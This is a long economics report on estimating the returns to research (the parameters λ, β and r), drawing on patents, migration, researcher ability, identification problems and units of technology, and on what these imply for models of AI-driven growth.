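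Lags alone would not change β much. If research takes 20 years to affect growth, we should compare today's growth with the smaller research effort of 20 years ago. But if effort grows by 4.3% a year, the lag lowers it by the same proportion at every date, so research productivity falls just as fast. A lag would matter more if the growth rate of research effort had changed. When Alston and Pardey tried to reproduce the original series, they found that effort grew faster in the earlier decades. In that case, a lag would match recent growth with faster-growing research and make the fall in research productivity steeper.

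The possibility that knowledge wears out challenges the interpretation more seriously, but accounting for it gives a similar value for the returns to research effort. In the models that Alston and Pardey describe, technology rises by a fixed percentage for every 1% increase in the stock of useful knowledge. If research grows at a steady rate, the knowledge stock eventually grows at that rate too, and the fixed percentage then plays the same role as r. Dividing TFP growth of 1.65% by research growth of 4.3% gives 0.38, within the range of the other method's estimates.

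The two accounts differ most when research effort stops growing. With β = 3.1 and knowledge that doesn't wear out, technology keeps improving ever more slowly, whereas it reaches a ceiling if knowledge wears out. Alston and Pardey reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but a growth model with their assumption that knowledge wears out would predict less long-run progress from a fixed research workforce.

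### Patents that no longer keep up growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split the path from research to growth into two steps and followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found no decline in the first step, from research to patents. The average number of patents per unit of research rose, and a given percentage increase in research raised patents by at least as large a percentage as before.

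In the second step, firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. Growth not accounted for by patents declined. Fort and her co-authors conclude that firms' own innovation has contributed as much to growth in recent decades as it did before, and that other sources of growth have weakened. The headline of an article in the magazine Asterisk says that ideas aren't getting harder to find, and the article suggests that they may be harder to sell.

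If other sources of TFP growth have weakened, the aggregate β is too high, because it is calculated as if the entire slowdown came from research. But the slowdown contributes less than a factor of 2 to the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Even if none of the slowdown came from research, and TFP growth from research had stayed at 1.65% throughout, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, and β would be about 2.6.

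Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms can file more patents for the same amount of invention, and earlier work that Zvi Griliches summarised in 1994 found that patents per research dollar were falling. Even if every patent represented one idea of constant quality, the second step relates growth in output per worker to *growth* in patents. That relationship is compatible with semi-endogenous growth, where a constant flow of new ideas yields a smaller percentage gain each year. Fort and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt the usual explanation of the slowdown, but their findings do not imply that β is zero.

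### Missing research and mismeasured productivity

US firms also use ideas from abroad, so American research is too narrow a measure of the effort behind US growth. Counting foreign researchers would lower β only if their number had grown more slowly than American research, which the available figures do not suggest. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015. With China and Russia included, the total rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that a broader measure would show a similar or larger fall in research productivity. For US farming, β is 2.2 with American research and 3.3 with global research, although the two estimates cover different years. A 2020 study by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

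Informal invention is harder to correct for. National accounts miss much of the work of lone inventors, mechanics and factory engineers, who probably did a larger share of all research in the 1930s than they do now. If so, true research effort has risen less than 23-fold. For example, if the accounts captured only a third of the effort in the 1930s but all of it today, effort would have risen about 8-fold, research productivity would have fallen by 3.6% a year, β would be about 2.2, and r would be 0.45. Nobody knows the right correction, but even this large one leaves β well above zero.

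TFP can rise without any new technology when workers move to better-run firms, and it can miss gains that prices do not capture. Guzey and colleagues call it a terrible measure of innovation.

The effect on β depends on when the errors occurred. If technology had improved twice as fast as TFP in every decade, research productivity would have fallen at the same rate, but β would be half as large, at about 1.5, and r would be 0.65. If statisticians missed half of technological progress only in the most recent period, the fall in research productivity would shrink from 41-fold to about 20-fold, and β would be about 2.5. To bring β to zero in this way, recent technology growth would have to be 41 times the measured rate.

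## Patents, migrations and the cost of adding researchers

The exponent λ is the ratio of the ideas an extra researcher adds to the ideas the average researcher finds. If λ is 0.75, an extra researcher finds 75% as many ideas as the average. The extra researcher may duplicate someone else's work, or may be less able than those who entered research earlier.

The size of this penalty is hard to estimate from economy-wide growth data. Research effort and technology have both risen fairly steadily for decades, so a low λ with a low β fits the data about as well as a high λ with a high β. For each λ, the table gives the β that fits US growth since the 1930s, calculated from the figures of Bloom and colleagues. The last two columns show the effect of a sudden tenfold rise in research effort, compared with an economy without the rise.

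| λ | β that fits | r | Growth rate just after the rise | Level of technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 10 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 5.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

The long-run gain varies only from 1.6-fold to 2.1-fold, but the immediate effect on growth varies more than sixfold.

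Many modellers assume a value for λ. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, uses 0.75 to estimate the benefits of funding research. He writes that he knows of no data that determine λ and that anything from 0.4 to 1 could be right. λ is even harder to estimate in narrower fields. Erdil and colleagues find that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort has no effect.

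### What a patent count records

Patent data allow many more comparisons than national growth rates do, because economists can compare firms, regions or countries whose research effort changed by different amounts. If one region doubles its research effort and its patents rise by 41% relative to a similar region, λ is about 0.5.

This works only if a patent represents the same amount of invention throughout. Suppose the region doubles its effort and finds 41% more ideas, but a new law also doubles the share of ideas that inventors patent. Patents then rise 2.8-fold, and the naive estimate of λ is 1.5 instead of 0.5. Comparing regions removes the effect of a legal change that applies equally to both, but not the effect of one that matters more in some industries, because regions specialise. Changes in how readily firms apply for patents could also explain why the studies that Griliches summarised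 found that patents per unit of research fell, while Fort and colleagues found that they rose.

Some researchers use patents to measure research effort instead of its results, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research. Measured effort then rises with no corresponding effect on technology, so the estimate of λ is too low.

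Patents also differ enormously in value, and a simple count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a major invention. Economists therefore often weight patents by how many later patents cite them. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, so a fair comparison counts only the citations each patent receives in a fixed period, such as its first ten years. Weighting by citations corrects for some differences in value, but patent data still leave out inventions that firms keep secret or cannot patent.

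### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies and looks for study features associated with high or low results. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, did this for the effect of existing knowledge on new knowledge. They later did the same for the effect of research effort, λ.

The average estimate of λ is about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort would produce 15% more ideas, and an extra researcher would add a fifth as much as the average one. Erdil and colleagues read this as evidence that researchers cannot easily divide up the work.

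There are good reasons to think that 0.2 is too low. Random errors in measured research effort push the estimate towards zero, because the variation they add has no effect on the output of ideas. Studies that used instrumental variables, which can correct for such errors by relying on changes in effort with an identifiable outside cause, produced higher estimates. So did studies that counted research workers and studies that allowed for links between countries. Research also takes years to produce results, so comparing effort and results in the same year misses part of the effect.

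Other features of the evidence, however, suggest a lower λ. Studies of rich countries alone gave lower values, and these countries do most of the world's research. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias, which usually makes published effects larger than the true ones. The individual results vary so much that the average supports a λ below 1 but gives little reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.5.

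The estimate of λ also depends on whether effort is measured in people or money. When many employers compete for the same scientists, wages rise, so doubling the research budget buys less than twice as much research. A λ estimated from spending includes this effect unless the economist corrects for wages.

The meta-analysis found that researchers produce more new ideas when the stock of existing ideas is larger, but the increase is slightly less than proportional. In this report's notation, β is above 0 but well below 1, which seems to contradict the value of 3.1 for the US economy.

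Part of the gap may come from the choice of units. Many studies measure ideas by patents, while the figure of 3.1 uses total factor productivity. If the stock of patents has to grow by 6% for productivity to grow by 1%, a β of 3 measured against productivity becomes 0.5 measured against patents, although the economy is the same. An AI growth model that tracks productivity therefore has to convert a β estimated from patents before using it. This conversion does not change λ, so λ is easier to carry over from one kind of study to another.

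### Resettled Germans and local growth

Migration provides a different kind of test, but people usually move to places that are already doing well, so it is hard to tell whether newcomers cause growth or follow it. This is less of a problem when the migration is forced.

After the Second World War, millions of Germans expelled from Eastern Europe had to settle in what remained of Germany. The economist Michael Peters combined data on their arrival with a model of regional growth. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) reports that Peters estimated φ at 0.88, which corresponds to a β of 0.12. The other values it lists, all from studies of long-run growth, correspond to a β between 2.6 and 20.

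With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, a β of 3.1 gives long-run technology growth of 0.3% a year, while a β of 0.12 gives more than 8%. The growth record does not immediately rule out such a low β, because an economy with that value would take centuries to approach its long-run rate. But the German estimate describes how a region responds to new people, not how the world's stock of ideas responds.

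A region can become more productive without adding to the world's stock of ideas. A larger local market may attract firms or make it worthwhile to adopt machines that already exist elsewhere. Some of the gain may come at the expense of the places the firms or workers left. A single district can also grow quickly for a long time by catching up, because it does not noticeably use up the world's easy ideas.

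Duplicated research is also hard to detect in regional data. If a new laboratory in one town makes a discovery a month before a laboratory elsewhere would have, the first town gains a patent that the other would otherwise have received. In a regional comparison, this counts as a gain from the new laboratory, although the world gets the discovery only a month sooner. The local λ is then higher than the λ for global progress.

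Comparing regions also creates a bias in the other direction. Because ideas are nonrival, a discovery in one region also helps the regions it is compared with. The comparison leaves out this shared benefit and so understates what the extra people contributed. Economists can't know in advance, for every case, whether these errors make the estimate too high or too low overall. They can try to correct for them with a model that includes trade and the spread of ideas between regions, but the estimate then depends on the model as well as on the migration.

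### When the added researchers are less able

Even without duplication, output per researcher could fall as research expands if the best researchers are already doing it. Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect in the United States. They define researchers as graduates in science, engineering or related jobs whose main activity is research or development. The number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

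Most of the growth in the number of researchers came from the expansion of higher education. Graduates rose from 10.5% of the labour force in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%.

Ekerdt and Wu infer the ability of researchers in 1960 from pay, because nobody measured it directly. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, in their ability as researchers and in their ability in other graduate jobs. They choose the path that suits them best, given its pay and its other benefits and drawbacks. If colleges admit the most able people first, expanding enrollment adds graduates whose ability is further and further below the earlier average. The spread of graduate earnings should then widen, as it did.

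The other main evidence comes from a survey that followed the same graduates from 2013 to 2015. People who moved into or out of research earned about 6% less than those who stayed in it. Among graduates in other jobs, movers earned about 16% more than stayers. If the people who move are those for whom the choice was close, a borderline researcher is slightly less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate in another job.

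The model fits these patterns best if the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu extend the period to 2021 and put the fall at 52.6%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. The falling share of graduates in research slightly raised average ability, because graduates less suited to research were more likely to choose other work.

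### How this can look like ideas getting harder to find

If the number of researchers rises sixfold and growth stays the same, output per researcher falls by a factor of six. The usual calculation attributes the whole fall to ideas becoming harder to find. But if the average researcher is half as able as before, total research ability has risen only about threefold, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains only a threefold fall.

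Ekerdt and Wu get a β of 1.8 from their count of researchers without correcting for ability. Correcting for ability with the rounded figures above lowers β to about 1.1. Their own, somewhat larger correction raises predicted long-run growth 1.85-fold, or by about half a percentage point a year, which implies a β of about 1.0.

Bloom and his co-authors partly anticipated this problem when they repeated their calculation with wages growing one percentage point a year faster. That was close to Ekerdt and Wu's later estimate of a 49% fall over 57 years, or 1.2% a year. Applying 1.2% to the whole period since 1930 reduces β from 3.1 to about 2.4 and raises r from 0.32 to 0.42. Long-run growth would then be about 1.3 times the original forecast. The near-doubling that Ekerdt and Wu report therefore depends on their data and period. In the longer series, research productivity falls faster, and declining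 ability explains a smaller part of the fall.

The correction matters for forecasts because average researcher ability falls only while the *share* of people who do research is rising. Once that share levels off, population growth adds researchers at every level of ability, so the average stays the same. Duplication, however, gets worse as the population grows because it depends on the *number* of researchers. A model that treats the whole historical decline as permanent will predict too little growth.

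### How solid the decline in ability is

Ekerdt and Wu's estimate assumes that selection explains the entire increase in the spread of graduate earnings. Pay could also have become more unequal because new technology rewarded some skills more than others, or because successful firms began to pay much more. By their sensitivity figures, the estimated decline in ability would be about 15% smaller if a tenth of the increase had other causes. They argue that the estimate could also be too small, since other sources of inequality may have weakened.

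The size of the implied effect is another reason for caution. The share of workers in research rose about 2.3-fold. If researchers' average ability fell by 49%, total research ability per worker in the economy rose by less than a fifth. Taken literally, the extra researchers who came from the rise in the share, rather than from labour force growth, each added on average only about a seventh as much as the average researcher of 1960. This seems extreme for people who completed science or engineering degrees and found research jobs.

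Several checks support a decline of some size:

- The model's estimate of selection into college is close to independent ones. It implies that the pay advantage of graduates would have been about 32% higher if their average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000. Earlier work by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee put this at about 30%.
- Scores on a military aptitude test were lower and more spread out among scientists and engineers who were young in 1997 than among those who were young in 1979. Other workers' scores showed no such change.
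- When Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes after 2002, the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially, according to a study by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato.

The patent evidence is weaker. Ekerdt and Wu grouped US inventors by the decade of their first patent and compared citations to the patents from their first ten years. After adjusting for the year of each patent, inventors who started in the 1990s received about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was about 30% for inventors who started in the 2000s and 43% for the 2010s group.

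They also counted breakthrough patents, using Bryan Kelly and colleagues' text-based measure. Inventors who started in the 2000s and 2010s again did worse. The difference between the 1980s and 1990s groups was too small to be clear after controlling for technological field and number of co-inventors.

But among patents granted in the same year, the later group always has less experience. If inventors improve with practice, the later groups will look worse even when they are equally able. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of experience from that of ability. They note that average experience is similar across the groups, at about two years, but this does not remove the difference within each year. Newcomers may also need longer to master a larger body of knowledge, which would be a form of ideas getting harder to find.

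The model also holds the distribution of ability in the population fixed. Better schools, health or graduate training could have raised everyone's ability, in which case the average ability of researchers would have fallen by less than 49%. Selection would still have reduced the gain from hiring more researchers.

### Where the recruits come from

These results imply that no single λ describes every way of expanding research. If the population grows and the share of people doing research stays the same, average ability does not change, and only duplication reduces what each newcomer adds. Expanding college to supply more researchers is much less effective in the model. The 2.3-fold increase in the research share raised total research ability only as much as a λ of about 0.2 would imply, even without duplication.

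Recruiting existing graduates into research looks far better. The pay gap between movers and stayers suggests that these recruits are only slightly less able than the average researcher, at least while there are few of them. A policy that moves engineers from other jobs into laboratories could therefore have a much higher short-run λ than the past sixty years suggest. Identical copies of an AI researcher would avoid the decline in ability but would still face the limits on parallel work.

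Immigration is another source of able recruits. Foreign-born workers made up 5.6% of the US labour force in 1970 and about 18% in 2021, and foreign-born graduates were about twice as likely as US-born graduates to do research. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 37.6% over this period if foreign-born and US-born workers have the same distribution of ability. If differences in ability explain all the differences between the two groups in pay and in the share doing research, the estimated fall is 31.7%.

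They regard the second figure as a bound, because it implies that the average immigrant's research ability is at the 95th percentile of US-born workers. Even at that bound, most of the decline remains. A scientist's move to the United States adds to the world's stock of ideas only the difference between what she discovers there and what she would have discovered at home.

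## Which parameters the data can and cannot identify

A model of AI-driven growth has to predict how technology responds when research effort rises much faster than it ever has. That response depends on both λ and β, but data from a century of fairly steady growth mainly identify their ratio, r. Even r is hard to interpret unless the modeller specifies the unit in which technology is measured.

### What steady growth reveals

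Taking logarithms of the idea production function and following them over time gives an equation for how the growth rate of technology changes:

d(log g_A)/dt = λ · g_L − β · g_A

Here g_L is the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort speeds progress up, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. When growth is steady, the two effects cancel, so

g_A/g_L = λ/β = r

When research effort and technology both grow at constant rates, every pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits the data equally well. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.33%, λ = 1 with β = 3 fits exactly, but so does λ = 0.2 with β = 0.6. Even λ = 0 with β = 0 fits, which would mean that technology improves at a constant rate regardless of research effort.

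Adding countries does not help if they are also growing steadily. An economy where effort grows by 6% and technology by 2% has the same r of one third, so it is consistent with all the same pairs.

US growth has not been perfectly steady. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by 1.65%, while the growth rate of TFP itself shrank by about 0.8% of its value each year. Putting these averages into the equation gives

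β = (4.3λ + 0.8)/1.65

This is still one equation with two unknowns. Dividing 1.65 by 4.3 gives an r of 0.38, while setting λ to 1 and calculating β gives 0.32, because the division ignores the slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio of growth rates for AI research. They warn that it holds only while progress is steady, and they would not expect steady progress if AI systems began to speed up their own improvement.

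### A hundredfold rise in research effort

Suppose effort has long grown by 4% a year and technology by 1.33%. Effort then suddenly rises a hundredfold and continues to grow by 4% from its new level. The exact solution that Erdil and colleagues derive for the idea production function gives the level of technology t years later:

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + 100^λ · (e^(0.04λt) − 1)

The table compares the two pairs from above. It shows how many times higher technology is than it would have been without the rise.

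| Time since the rise | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.2, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.70 | 1.02 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 years | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 years | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Long run | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With λ = 1, technology initially grows 100 times as fast as before, and most of the eventual gain arrives within a decade. With λ = 0.2, it initially grows only 2.5 times as fast, and much of the gain is still to come after a century. Data from before the rise could not have distinguished the two economies.

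### Dividing growth rates and running regressions

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate the parameters. The simplest, which they call the naive method, divides the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, US TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

The method assumes that growth is steady, or at least that technology responds quickly to effort. Erdil and colleagues show that the naive ratio approaches the true r when effort keeps rising and λ is large. When λ is small, technology responds slowly to changes in effort, so recent growth rates can be a misleading guide to r. For a chess program, the naive ratio was almost three times their more careful estimate.

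Linear regression tries to estimate λ and β separately. In logarithms, the idea production function is a straight-line relationship:

log g_A = log θ − β · log A + λ · log L

A regression estimates λ and β by finding the values that best explain why growth was faster in some periods than in others. This requires technology to improve in every period, because the regression uses the logarithm of the growth rate, and a negative number has no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not run the regression on it. Using longer periods would remove the negative values, but it would leave fewer observations and hide changes in effort within each period.

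Estimates from other regressions vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, many of them based on patents. For the OECD countries, Michael Porter and Scott Stern estimated λ at 0.39 to 0.48 and β at about −0.2 to 0.2 with one specification. When they allowed for ideas from abroad and for changes in research productivity over time, λ ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 and β from 0.1 to almost 1. Whether β was positive therefore depended on the specification, even for the same group of countries.

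### Modelling chance

The third method is maximum likelihood, which Roodman also used for world output. It requires a model of how chance affects progress. In the version that Erdil and colleagues applied to TFP, research determines how fast a random process runs, so more effective research produces both more progress on average and larger random fluctuations.

Erdil and colleagues report that the choice of random process substantially changes estimates of λ, β and r, even though the difference looks minor in the equations. One version treats each unit of research as having its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. Another assumes that all the research done at one moment is lucky or unlucky together.

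With 66 yearly changes in US TFP, the best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. These values imply an r of 0.245, close to the naive 0.27. To measure the uncertainty in r, Erdil and colleagues refitted the model 100 times using the bootstrap, a resampling method. The standard error of r was 17.4, because r is the ratio λ/β and becomes very large when the estimate of β is near zero. Six of the 100 fits had a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

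Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the data could rule out λ = 0, meaning that research effort has no effect on TFP. The data could not rule it out at the usual standard of significance. If effort had no effect, chance alone would make it appear to matter at least this much about 13% of the time. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort influences TFP.

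The US record does not prove that more researchers caused more growth, because the estimate of λ is too imprecise to rule out zero. The estimate is also consistent with λ = 1 or λ = 2, so it is not evidence that research is useless. The case for a positive λ has to come from elsewhere, such as the many technologies whose origins in research are well documented. Once we accept that λ is well above zero, the US data support an r of roughly a quarter to a third.

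The fourth method is Bayesian inference, which combines the data with a *prior*, a range of values that seemed plausible beforehand. Erdil and colleagues suggest a deliberately vague prior that gives λ and β each a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. They applied it only to software fields where they had a single average growth rate, not to TFP. Even that one growth rate narrowed the range for r considerably, but the result also depended on their assumption about the initial speed of progress.

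A Bayesian estimate for TFP would still have the basic problem that the data identify only the ratio r = λ/β. If the data fix r at 0.25, a researcher whose prior puts λ near 1 will conclude that β is about 4, and one whose prior puts it near 0.2 will conclude that β is about 0.8. Both will report fairly narrow ranges, but most of the information about λ will come from the prior.

### Series that rise together

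The standard errors are large mainly because technology and effort have risen together. In the US data, the correlation between them is about 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of useful observations by 1 − ρ². Since 1 − 0.974² is about 0.05, 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three or four years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

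Measuring research effort and technology monthly instead of yearly would add little information, because the two would still rise together. A longer record would help only if it included periods when they moved differently.

### Effort that responds to progress

Regression and maximum likelihood also assume that research effort does not depend on how fast progress is likely to be. But companies hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so fast progress and high effort coincide even if the extra researchers contribute little. This makes the estimate of λ too high.

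The bias can also go the other way. Bloom and colleagues note that chip companies often treat the doubling of transistor density as a target. Suppose they meet it by hiring as many researchers as it takes to keep density growing at 35% a year. The growth rate then varies only randomly, so a regression would put both λ and β near zero, even though the companies need more researchers every year to sustain that growth.

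An instrumental variable could correct this bias if it affected progress only through research effort. A budget cut made for unrelated political reasons might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none convincing.

### Inputs and outputs nobody measures

Research also depends on equipment and on discoveries in other fields. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light among their case studies, but they could not construct a data series covering all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

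The choice of which research to count can change the estimate of β considerably. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that research productivity in chips fell 8-fold between 1971 and 2014 by its narrowest measure for the whole industry, but 347-fold when counting only Intel's research. Intel was tiny in 1971, so its research effort grew much faster than the industry's. With λ = 1, the 8-fold fall implies a β of about 0.14, and the 347-fold fall implies about 0.39.

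Dividing research spending by wages understates the growth in research effort when equipment gets cheaper relative to wages, because the same money buys more equipment. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending, which is valid if laboratories choose the cheapest combination of inputs. Suppose a tenth of US research spending went on equipment whose price fell by 10% a year relative to wages. True effort would then have grown by about 5.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and the naive r would be 0.31 instead of 0.38.

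Technology is also hard to measure, because errors in the figures for output, labour, capital and education all carry over into TFP. For China after 1978, Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins estimated TFP growth of 3.6% a year from official data. In another widely used dataset, which has a higher estimate of China's output in 1978, TFP growth is near zero. No statistical method can recover r from a growth rate this uncertain.

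### Delays

Erdil and colleagues fit versions of the equation in which research improves technology immediately. A delay barely affects r when effort grows steadily, as the earlier discussion of farm research showed. It affects λ much more, which describes how growth responds when effort changes.

Suppose λ is 1, effort doubles, and the extra research takes five years to have any effect. Growth stays the same for five years and then doubles, so over the first decade it averages about 1.5 times its old rate. A researcher who ignored the delay would calculate a λ of 0.58, because 2^0.58 is about 1.5. The error would be larger over a shorter period, and over the first five years alone the estimate would be zero.

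### The units of technology

Better data would not solve the problem of units. Suppose one researcher measures technology as A and another as Z = A^k, where k is a positive constant. Z grows k times as fast as A, and A^(−β) is the same as Z^(−β/k), so the idea production function becomes

g_Z = kθ · L^λ · Z^(−β/k)

The second researcher finds the same λ, but β/k instead of β and k·r instead of r, even though both researchers are describing the same technology and the same research.

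This is why we cannot conclude from the βs of 0.2 for transistors and 3.1 for TFP that chips were a better field for research than the economy as a whole. To compare them, we would need to know how much a doubling of transistors is worth. If it makes a computer 10% more valuable to its user, k is about 0.14, and chips measured by value have a β of about 1.45 and an r of about 0.7 instead of 5. If a doubling added only 4.6% to the computer's value, chips would have the same β as the whole economy.

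Life expectancy is an extreme case because it rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade while research effort grows exponentially. To fit the equation, A could be defined as exp(c × life expectancy). Any positive c would work, so β could be any positive number.

The size of r depends on the unit, although λ and the sign of β do not, so "r above 1" has no meaning by itself. The threshold comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems do all the research and doubling A doubles the effective research workforce. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

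More generally, suppose a 1% rise in A raises effective research effort by m%. The explosion condition is then

r · m > 1

Changing the unit from A to A^k multiplies r by k and divides m by k, so their product stays the same. For the product to exceed 1, m must exceed 0.2 with r = 5 for transistors, but about 3.1 with r = 0.32 for TFP. In the TFP case, each doubling of TFP would have to raise research effort more than 8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that rescaling their index of AI capabilities changes individual parameters but not the strength of the whole loop.

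A single number may not be enough to describe the AI workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual models measure research in units of efficiency, which hides the difference between running AI systems more cheaply and making them able to do new tasks. If that difference matters, m may change as AI improves, and no choice of unit will keep it constant.

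### Two kinds of productivity

Growth models themselves use different units for technology. Many of them write output as

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L here stands for all labour, and α is capital's share of income. Technology in this form is *labour-augmenting*, because doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. Measured TFP multiplies output directly:

Y = Z · K^α · L^(1−α)

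Comparing the two gives Z = A^(1−α). With α at one third, a doubling of A raises Z by only 59%.

Bloom and colleagues use both forms. In their theoretical model, productivity augments labour, but their data since 1950 come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' multifactor productivity series, which measures productivity as a multiplier on output. Their β of 3.1 therefore applies to Z. They also add back to the series the contribution that the Bureau attributes to research and other intellectual property.

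A model with labour-augmenting technology needs converted values. Since A = Z^1.5, β falls to about 2.1 and r rises from 0.32 to 0.48. If research effort grows by 1% a year, the converted values give long-run growth in income per person of 0.48% a year. Using the unconverted values would give 0.32% and underestimate the returns to research by a third.

Jones writes output as A^σ times labour, where A is the stock of ideas and σ determines how much a larger stock raises output. Income then depends on σ·r, so a researcher can choose any unit for ideas as long as they adjust σ to match.

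### What would separate λ from β

If research effort changed suddenly, the immediate jump in growth would identify λ, and the speed at which growth then fell back would identify β.

A freeze in effort would be even more informative about β. If effort stopped growing in the economy where technology grows by 1.33% a year, the growth rate would take 25 years to halve with β = 3 and 125 years with β = 0.6. The change in effort has to last long enough for economists to distinguish its effect from the usual fluctuations in productivity. It also needs a cause unrelated to the prospects of the research, as in the natural experiments in migration.

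Comparing fields at different stages could provide similar evidence. Two fields with equally advanced technology but different numbers of researchers would help identify λ, and two with the same number of researchers but different levels of technology would help identify β. These comparisons require a common unit and fields that are otherwise alike, and both requirements are hard to meet outside a single industry.

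AI companies could run experiments that economists studying whole countries cannot. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of research labour and computing power, mainly to find out how well one can replace the other. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

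An experiment of this kind could measure how much a larger team achieves, but it would miss duplication between teams. It would also provide little information about β, because all the teams start from the same level of technology. The λ it measured might apply only to sudden changes, because Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to matter more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually.

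## Whether the returns to research stay constant across economic eras

Kremer and Roodman estimated the returns to research from thousands of years in which most people hunted or farmed. Bloom and colleagues used data from the United States since the 1930s. Anyone who uses either estimate in a model of AI-driven growth assumes that it will also hold in a new kind of economy. We can partly check that assumption by asking whether λ and β stayed constant through the last such change, from farming to industry.

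### Growth can change while λ and β stay the same

Research effort is the population multiplied by the share of its working time that goes into research. The earlier equation for changes in the growth rate of technology therefore becomes

d(log g_A)/dt = λ · (g_share + g_P) − β · g_A

where g_share is the growth rate of the research share and g_P is population growth. In a Malthusian economy, g_P equals g_A/s, where s is land's share of output.

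Suppose λ = 1, β = 1, s is one third and the research share is constant. In a Malthusian economy, growth accelerates, with B = 2/3. Suppose instead that richer people stop having larger families, and population grows by 1% a year regardless of technology. With the same λ and β, technology growth now tends towards a steady 1% a year. If population stops growing, technology growth fades towards zero.

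Higher output stopped leading to a larger population, and this is enough to explain why hyperbolic growth ended after the 1960s. The end of hyperbolic growth is therefore not evidence that the returns to research fell.

A rising research share has the opposite effect and speeds up growth for as long as it lasts.

### How income stopped raising population

Historians of population divide the *demographic transition* into two phases. Death rates fall first, so population grows faster. Birth rates then fall more quickly than death rates, and population growth slows. Jones built both phases into a growth model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999, final version published 2001).

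People in the model divide their time between working and raising children. A higher wage makes it easier to feed a large family, but it also raises the earnings that parents give up to look after one. At low wages the cost of food matters more, and at high wages the lost earnings do, so birth rates rise and then fall as wages increase. Death rates fall throughout. Jones fitted these relationships to a few observations, some of which he describes as rough guesses:

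| Income per person (1990 dollars) | Population growth per year in the fitted model |
|---|---|
| 250 | −0.05% |
| 948 | 1.05% |
| 2,792 | 1.79% |
| 4,533 | 1.81% |
| 20,000 | 0.77% |
| 50,000 | −0.04% |

Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, published in 2000, explains the fall in births differently. In their theory, a larger population speeds up technological progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more. Roodman calls it perhaps the most comprehensive theory of its kind, because it can account for the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition together through the interaction of fertility, education, technology and land.

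As societies grow richer, their populations no longer grow faster, but education lets each person do more research and so partly replaces population growth as a source of new ideas. An economist who counts only the number of people would see growth continue while population growth slowed, and might wrongly conclude that ideas had become easier to find. Education can replace population growth only temporarily if, as Jones argued in his later work, years of schooling cannot increase indefinitely.

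The link between income and population was weak long before it reversed. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that a doubling of real income in England between 1250 and 1870 raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. They estimate that the population took between 115 and 356 years to recover half its losses after a plague, depending on whether they allowed for changes in how many days people worked. When they held days worked constant, they could not rule out that income had no effect on population growth.

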